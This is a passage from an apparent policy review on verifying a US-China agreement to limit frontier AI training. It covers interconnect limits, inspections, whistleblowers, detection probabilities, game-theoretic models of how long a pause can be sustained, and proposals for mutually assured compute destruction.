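Inspectors could check the record without repeating all the work. Suppose an operator disguises a forbidden run as 300 permitted jobs, and inspectors rerun a random 1% of all jobs. The chance that they pick at least one of the 300 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes that the record covers every chip and that rerunning a false entry always exposes it. The inspectors would also need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

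A simpler method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. This hinders training far more than inference, because chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on two connected machines with two chips each. In one comparison, training sent about a gigabyte a second between the machines, while inference averaged about ten kilobytes, roughly 100,000 times less. A limit of one megabyte a second stopped the forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

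The experiment also gives some of the few published clues about false alarms. Generating images, a permitted use, produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second, fairly close to the limit. Loading a permitted model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading. A training method designed to communicate less cut the traffic to about a hundredth, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it still did not get around the limit. The test used four chips, whereas a commercial data centre has tens of thousands, and the prototype relied on the operator to confirm that its own readings were accurate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the approach promising but say that their test was unrealistic in several ways.

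A declared site could also contain undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing a practice from the IAEA, which checks the design of nuclear facilities. Inspectors would compare a data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Estimates of when governments could verify what happens inside data centres range from about a year to several years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes needs special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could examine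 evidence without revealing secrets.

Harack and colleagues deliberately made the technical problem hard by assuming that small data centres could train large models together with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that inspectors might have to verify even military and intelligence work without learning its content. If their scheme works under those conditions, it should also work under easier ones. But the forecast depends on a serious effort, and political obstacles could arise even if the engineering went well.

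Other forecasts are shorter. *Introducing Plan A* says that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests about a year for measures that include erasing the chips' memory every few minutes and recomputing their output. Its author guesses that developers would then need at least another year to find algorithms that get around these measures, unless AI sped up the research. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they had studied needed years of development, but that more physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much access governments would accept. A treaty that let inspectors live at every data centre could start sooner than one that relied on sealed devices.

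The Safe AI Forum published the newest assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. Its American and Chinese contributors discuss three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Natural examples would be audits, cryptographic records and limits on a data centre's network. The contributors write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies. It is encouraging that people from both countries could agree on this description of the problem, but the paper doesn't provide a detection probability that a modeller could use.

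### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People who know about a secret project can reveal things that no sensor detects, such as its purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement, and note that such measures have strong precedents. MIRI's draft would protect and reward researchers who report illegal projects.

The number of staff on a secret project doesn't give a reliable probability of detection. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%. For 100 employees it would be 39%. But the Soviet biological weapons programme kept its secrets for years despite having tens of thousands of employees. Employees' chances of reporting aren't independent when they fear prison, believe in the project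 or can't contact a foreigner. The 0.5% is also invented, and there is no good way to measure the true figure for an AI project in the United States or China.

Intelligence services can intercept communications, recruit agents and break into computer networks. Their record is mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how much these methods would add to satellite images and chip records. A government deciding whether to sign would have its own estimate, but deterrence depends on its rival's estimate, which would be different. If a service keeps its best methods secret, it may catch more violations, but a rival may underestimate the risk of being caught and cheat anyway.

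### Putting a number on detection

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how AI could change the chance of discovering a secret nuclear programme. It adjusts one part of its formula to match an IAEA target of a roughly 90% chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, then treats this as a 10% chance of missing undeclared enrichment. That inference is doubtful even for nuclear weapons, because a target is not a measured success rate, and material missing from a known store is easier to notice than an undeclared plant. The model also assumes a detection probability of exactly 50% when its main index is zero. Applying either number to a cap on AI training would be even harder to justify.

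A modeller could try to estimate the probability of detection by combining the chances for each method. Suppose, for illustration, that chip tracking has a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, satellites have a 50% chance and whistleblowers have a 30% chance. If the three methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 79%. If they tend to fail together, because a state that is good at hiding a site is also good at controlling its staff, the combined probability could be as low as 50%. Nobody has evidence for these percentages or for independence, and the assumption of independence matters more here.

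With most detection methods, the chance of discovering a secret project accumulates over time. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of finding one each month. A run on 1,000 chips lasts about one month, so inspectors who could look only for the run itself would have a 5% chance of finding it. If the state also needed a year to collect the chips and build the site, and inspectors had the same monthly chance during that year, the total probability would rise to 49%. It would pass Gan's 32% in the eighth month. Evidence of preparations, such as missing chips or unexplained construction, can therefore be far more useful than a faster way to recognise training. On declared chips, a system like Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype could raise an alert within minutes, but people would still have to investigate before anyone could call the activity a violation.

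Inspectors would face more false alarms if they looked for smaller sites. The share of innocent data centres that would look suspicious is unknown. If it were 1%, the estimates cited in *How to Catch a GPU* would imply at most 13 false alarms among the world's sites above 10 MW, but between 100 and 300 among those above 0.1 MW. Inspectors would need to visit each of these sites or check it in some other reliable way, and some would contain military or commercial secrets.

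The cost of detection is only partly known. Commercial satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Photographing all of China once would cost about $140 million at $15 per square kilometre and nearly $3 billion at $300. Governments could reduce this by using their own satellites and looking only at places with enough electricity for a frontier training run. There is no comparable figure for a complete system with inspectors, new hardware and slower data centres.

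Realistic exercises could replace some of these assumptions with evidence. One team would try to hide a cluster under rules that both governments had agreed, and another would try to find it. To show with 95% confidence that their success rate was at least 90%, the searchers would have to find 29 hidden clusters in a row. Daley recommends joint testing before governments commit to positions in treaty negotiations. He cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban, and warns that there isn't that much time for AI. Tests can't settle how small a run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, or with what probability. Daley regards these as political choices about how much risk to accept.

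### Why a fixed cap gets harder to verify

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a treaty has to lower its cap at the same rate to keep up. The violation that inspectors must find then becomes smaller and faster:

| Years after signing | 1,000 H100s match a 10^24 run of today in | 10,000 H100s match a 10^27 run of today in |
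|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 2 | 3 days | 11 months |
| 4 | 9 hours | 5 weeks |

The last column is more worrying. A site near the limit of what satellites have reliably found would at first be far too slow to produce a much stronger model, but after four years it could do so in just over a month. Faster chips would shorten the time further. Lowering the cap also wouldn't stop all progress, because some models gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them. Daley points out that this requires no new training run.

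The rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain, and a treaty would probably change it. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, so they might discover them more slowly if there were less training. A secret project with few chips could run fewer experiments of its own and would depend more on what others published.

Distributed training could also make secret runs harder to detect. If developers learn to train efficiently over slower connections between sites, they can split one run across many small sites, and the size of any single site becomes weaker evidence of the size of the run. Inspectors would have to add up the work of sites that might belong to different companies or be in different countries.

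In April 2026, MIRI concluded that its draft treaty did not deal well enough with violations distributed across many sites, and broadened its definition of the clusters that owners must register. In its simulation, the change nearly doubles the cost of a large distributed violation, and the violator needs five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI also judges that a state would be very unlikely to keep such an operation secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites.

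A treaty could try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but it would then need to verify those restrictions too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared organisations or chips, and ranks them by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. A new algorithm may begin as an idea shared by a few people, so inspectors would probably depend more on interviews and whistleblowers than they would when verifying the cap.

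## How long would states have to respond to secret training?

A government can do little about a secret training project that it discovers only after the project has succeeded. The response window is the time between the start of a secret violation and the point when it is too late to respond. Gan estimates this window for a long pause in frontier development by combining a month-by-month model of AI progress with the game whose payoffs are 2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6. In the model, a pause of three years or more is preferable if both countries are certain to comply. If they can cheat, the pause becomes hard to sustain after about a year and a half, because the response window shrinks as the pause continues.

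### A pause that both countries keep

The model of AI progress comes from a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country gets from one point to the other in 18 months. Stronger AI speeds up research, so the second half of the improvement takes only about three months.

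Using a dangerous model carries a risk of catastrophe every month, and training a stronger one carries a risk with every step up in capability. Safety research reduces both. Normally 5% of a country's computing power goes to safety research, and a year of this work cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. During a pause, a country can also shift to safety research the half of its computing power that it would otherwise spend on making models stronger. By Gan's formula, safety research then advances just over twice as fast, and a year of it cuts the later danger to about 11%.

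The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe when both countries pause for a fixed time and then resume development. The last column repeats the calculation for slower AI progress, with 36 months instead of 18.

| | 18-month progress | 36-month progress |
|---|---|---|
| Race with no pause | 80% | 87% |
| 12-month mutual pause | 27% | – |
| 24-month mutual pause | 7% | 26% |
| 36-month mutual pause | 2.3% | 10% |
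| 48-month mutual pause | 1.5% | – |

If compliance were certain, only the cost of waiting would count against a longer pause.

These figures also assume that when one country reaches the end, the danger from the other country's AI stops, for example because the winner intervenes. If the second country's programme also continues to the end, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. In the model, the follower, the country that starts behind, learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so its programme is still very dangerous when it reaches the end. The assumption that makes long pauses look so safe also makes winning more valuable, because one of the things a government would fear about losing is the winner's power to shut down its AI programme.

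Several of the inputs are guesses from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals written in "the better part of a week". It supposes, "for the sake of example", that full-speed development would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and that good regulation could lower the risk to about 40%. Gan uses the 40% to work out how productive safety research is, although the AI Futures Project gave that number for a different policy. The companion paper treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain, and finds that a regulator can't guarantee both a limit on monthly risk and a deadline for development without knowing how low that productivity might be. The agreement model uses a single value, so its percentages are better for comparing pauses than for predicting what any of them would achieve.

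If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the risk is 29%, almost as low as with a mutual pause of the same length. But the leader would be overtaken if it paused any longer. Some milder forms of restraint by one country increase risk in the model. A limit on monthly risk that binds only the leader reduces the risk from its own AI from 75% to 65% if nobody else is developing any. But if the follower is racing, the same limit raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up.

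### How fast the follower catches up

The window depends on how quickly the follower could reach the paused leader in secret. In the model it advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge that the leader has already developed. If a is the monthly progress from its own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower's speed is

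a + δG.

If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Suppose the follower is six steps behind and both countries advance by one step a month. The follower gets 0.8 of each step from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. When the leader stops, the follower at first keeps moving at almost one step a month. By the time it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 0.4 of a step a month, because there is less left to learn from the leader. At the end, the follower advances only by the 0.2 from its own research. Catching up takes about 12 months, twice as long as the six-month lead. If the follower had relied entirely on its own research, it would have taken six months.

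The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, then calculates how much diffusion would explain both. In the full model, where the follower's research speeds up as its computing power and its models improve, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share. In the simpler version with constant research speed, it ranges from 58% for an eight-month lead to 94% for a four-month lead.

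### Enough monitoring, at a price both would pay

Gan bases the four payoffs on what a government would have left in each outcome. Survival is worth 1, complete strategic control adds 4, and an equal share of control adds 2. A catastrophe destroys all of this value. Developing AI and waiting each also lower a government's payoff.

| | Chance of no catastrophe | Value without a catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
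|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It alone cheats (T) | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It alone complies (S) | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A government that discovered cheating would restart development because it would gain more than it lost. It would win back half the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40% risk of catastrophe, and lose 0.8, of which 0.6 is for development and 0.2 is for the greater danger to the country's survival.

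Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating with these payoffs it has to reach about 32%, which means that

mw ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But each country also has to pay for it, at an assumed price of 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from replacing a race with mutual compliance. The rate of findings can't be higher than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least

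0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

Gan's critical window is a threshold for how long a cheater would need to succeed. If cheating would take less time than this, the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the treaty is worth, and at least one country refuses to take part. If it would take longer, both countries can afford enough monitoring, and Gan describes cooperation as "supportable".

Modest monitoring is enough at first. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to produce a finding only once every 31 months on average. This monitoring lowers each country's payoff from 2.5 to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 it would get in a race.

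### Why the window shrinks

While both countries observe a pause, neither country's AI improves, so the visible gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in the second year begins from the same capability as one that starts on the first day, but it has much more computing power and catches up with the leader sooner.

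| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the follower could do research four times as fast, but its catch-up time has only halved, because extra chips speed up its own research but not diffusion. The catch-up time falls below the critical window in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but the treaty would fail because the verification required would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

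A fixed standard for detection would fail too. Suppose negotiators required inspectors to discover any violation within a year, which is fast enough at the start. If the follower began cheating in month 12 and was discovered ten months later, the inspectors would have met the standard, but the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month.

These figures apply to a pause planned to last 36 months. Gan suggests an earlier restart as one remedy but doesn't work out how much earlier. A follower that started cheating in month 18.9 would catch up with the leader around month 25.8. If the treaty ended before then, the leader would already have resumed training. By this rough estimate, a pause of up to about 25 months could hold throughout, as long as both governments valued the shorter treaty as much as the 36-month one.

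A shorter pause would probably be worth less, since it leaves more danger. If the risk under compliance rose from 10% to 15%, C would fall to 2.35 and the critical window would grow to about 9.8 months. The longest pause that held throughout would then be 17 or 18 months. The four payoffs also leave out what a follower would gain from having closed half the gap by the time of the restart. So a planner who assumed compliance would prefer 36 months to 24, and 24 to 18, while one who took cheating into account might have to choose 18.

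### What moves the date

The final month in which cooperation is supportable depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
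| The leader would keep 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| AI progress takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The price of monitoring matters most. At half the assumed price, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of 36, by which point the scheduled restart is too close for a cheater to catch up first. At double the price, the critical window is nearly 14 months, so the treaty fails on the first day. Nobody has measured this price, which differs by a factor of four between the two cases. Gan presents the dates as conditional on the inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

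Some evidence on the growth of computing power suggests that the window would shrink more slowly than in the example. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which corresponds to a doubling time of between seven and eight months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 put the growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months, well below the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI reports for 2023. OpenAI's computing power, however, grew about fourfold a year. A treaty might also slow investment, since companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for frontier training. Gan leaves this effect out.

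### Rivals that are nearly equal

The example gives the follower very little computing power. Its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date, which is what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If it relied less on diffusion and more on its own research, the window would be shorter from the start:

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Window at the start | Last supportable month |
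|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 months | Never supportable |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Never supportable |

China probably has more computing power than the example assumes. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports the shares of world computing power that Plan A assumes. Before the deal, the United States has 80% and China has 8%, a tenth as much. By the square-root rule, China's own research would be about 32% as fast as America's, and the last supportable month would be around the sixth. Plan A assumes that by 2040 the United States will have 35% and China 20%. At that ratio, cooperation would never be supportable at the assumed price of monitoring.

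Comparing single sites suggests a similar gap today. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Two data centres are only a rough guide to two countries, but 1.7% looks too low for China as a whole.

The window needs a different definition when two countries have equally capable AI, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no affordable monitoring works. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4, and if it takes the full 18 months, until month 22.8.

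The leader may also want to cheat. In the example, the follower always has 12 months to respond if it does, but growing computing power would help a secret American programme as much as a Chinese one. If the leader's lead becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the last supportable month comes earlier, at 12.4, because the leader is also tempted to cheat.

The division of power after a race also matters. If the leader expected 55% of control instead of half, it would have less reason to cheat, but the follower would have more, because it would get less from an agreement that preserved its weaker position. Cooperation would then end in month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. If the follower expected 55%, cooperation would last until month 25.7. Negotiators who wanted a longer pause might therefore have to offer more to the country that is behind.

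### Sharing the safety work

An agreement can make compliance more attractive by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation of a 36-month pause, this requirement cuts the remaining risk by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The states can then sustain cooperation until month 25.5. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

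Checking whether research is really safety research could be expensive. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with improvements in capability, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell them apart. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of whatever they call safety research, so that nobody gains a private advantage by mislabelling it. Under an international pause, publication could also help a cheater, because a secret programme could use any capability research that slipped through. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, for example through better security, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while more openness would shorten it.

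### If the danger is greater, or smaller

The game uses a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, half the simulation's figure. Gan also solves the game with the simulation's risks, and the result is awkward for anyone who wants a pause because they think AI is extremely dangerous.

With an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, a leader that discovered cheating would rather wait than restart. Half the control would be worth only 0.4 after allowing for the risk, and development alone would cost 0.6. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. As safety research makes a race less deadly, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The shrinking window makes verification too expensive after month 10.4, so cooperation can be supported for little more than four months.

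Lowering the risk posed by the leader's full-speed development from 75% to 25% doesn't help. A race between the two countries would then carry a 28% risk. The threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth so much less that cooperation could be supported only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. The risks in the main example fall between these two cases and produce a much later date than either.

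In a model that assumes compliance, a pause helps most in the most dangerous case, where it cuts the risk from 80% to 2.3%. If states can cheat, however, a new treaty in that case would have no credible punishment behind it for the first half a year. The two governments would need another response for those months, such as disabling the cheater's data centres, or would have to do much of the safety research before relying on the threat of a race.

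### What counts as being overtaken

The window also depends on assuming that the leader loses as soon as the follower passes it during the pause. The simulation doesn't support this if winning means being the first to finish developing top-level AI. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to learn from and has to rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6.

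By that definition, the follower could never win by cheating, and a leader would have much less to fear from a long pause. Gan acknowledges this but says the game describes a situation in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself. For example, a government might use stronger AI to attack its rival's computer networks or weapons while it was ahead. The model doesn't cover the military question of whether a lead of a few months would be long enough for that. The result would also change if the follower had more computing power, since it would then slow down less after taking the lead.

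The model is also too pessimistic in assuming that the follower can run its entire normal research programme in secret, since large data centres are the easiest thing for inspectors to find. A hidden project would have only a small part of the country's chips. In the example with six steps, a project with a tenth of the follower's computing power would make about 0.06 of a step of progress a month from its own research instead of 0.2, and would take nearly 20 months to catch up instead of 12. A smaller project would also be harder to detect, which would offset some of the benefit of the longer window.

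But a cheater could prepare while still complying. In the model, research and diffusion both stop during the pause, whereas a real government could collect its rival's secrets for two years and use them all on the day it broke out. The gap would then close much faster than the table of catch-up times suggests.

Gan's single-round game keeps the payoffs the same at every review date, but complying in month 12 is worth 2.5 only if the pause will last as planned. If both governments expect it to collapse after month 18.9, complying in month 12 is worth less and cheating becomes more attractive. The pause could therefore collapse earlier than the model predicts. Repeated renewals might have the opposite effect, because a government that wanted the next extension would have more to lose by cheating.

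The game also has no false alarms or disputes over evidence, and the only drawback of monitoring it counts is the resources used. If inspections also revealed military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman expect, the two countries would accept less monitoring and the date would come sooner. The date would also come sooner if the game included the chance of a catastrophe before the cheater was caught, since late discovery would then harm the cheater less.

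A single economist at Texas A&M University wrote this working paper, dated November 2026. He states that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and that he checked all of it. The game's thresholds are easy to reproduce by hand from the stated payoffs, but the simulated catch-up times and risks are harder to check. Nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication yet. The finding that the window shrinks depends on few of the paper's numbers, because it follows whenever computing power grows and a cheater can use it, but the figure of month 18.9 depends on all of them.

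### Letting computing power grow

Forethought's essay, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion about Plan A by a different route. Plan A holds back AI software while allowing computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The essay uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the treaty broke down in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year would take two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day. Forethought compares the unused computing power to dry tinder. It counts forbidden algorithms as tinder too, because companies under Plan A publish their research and a cheater could use the banned methods immediately.

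These times are far shorter than Gan's, partly because they cover many more years of growth and partly because Gan assumes that ten times the computing power makes research only about three times as fast. If Forethought is right, inspectors who took several days to confirm a violation would be too late.

The AI Futures Project recognises that idle computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular messages from the other country. In theory, a government that detected cheating could then disable the cheater's computers within hours.

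Forethought doubts that the injured country would carry out the punishment that the treaty depends on, because it would fear losing its own data centres. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation discourages a first strike, but here it would discourage the punishment itself. The cheater might also have copied its new model to safety before losing its data centres. China would have a further reason to hold back, because the chips that each country keeps in storage would survive, and its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. The essay suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a single false alarm could then destroy much of the world's computing power before anyone had checked it.

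States could also stop building chips and data centres during the pause. In Gan's model this would stop the window from shrinking, because a secret programme that began in month 24 would have no more computing power than one that began on the first day. Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software, though it concedes that this has serious drawbacks. Developers can use extra computing power to run large models whose reasoning people can read, while more efficient software may be harder to understand. Such software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. The argument for a freeze is that governments could lift it later if it proved to be a mistake. If they let computing power grow and regretted it, they would have to persuade companies to destroy data centres that were already earning money.
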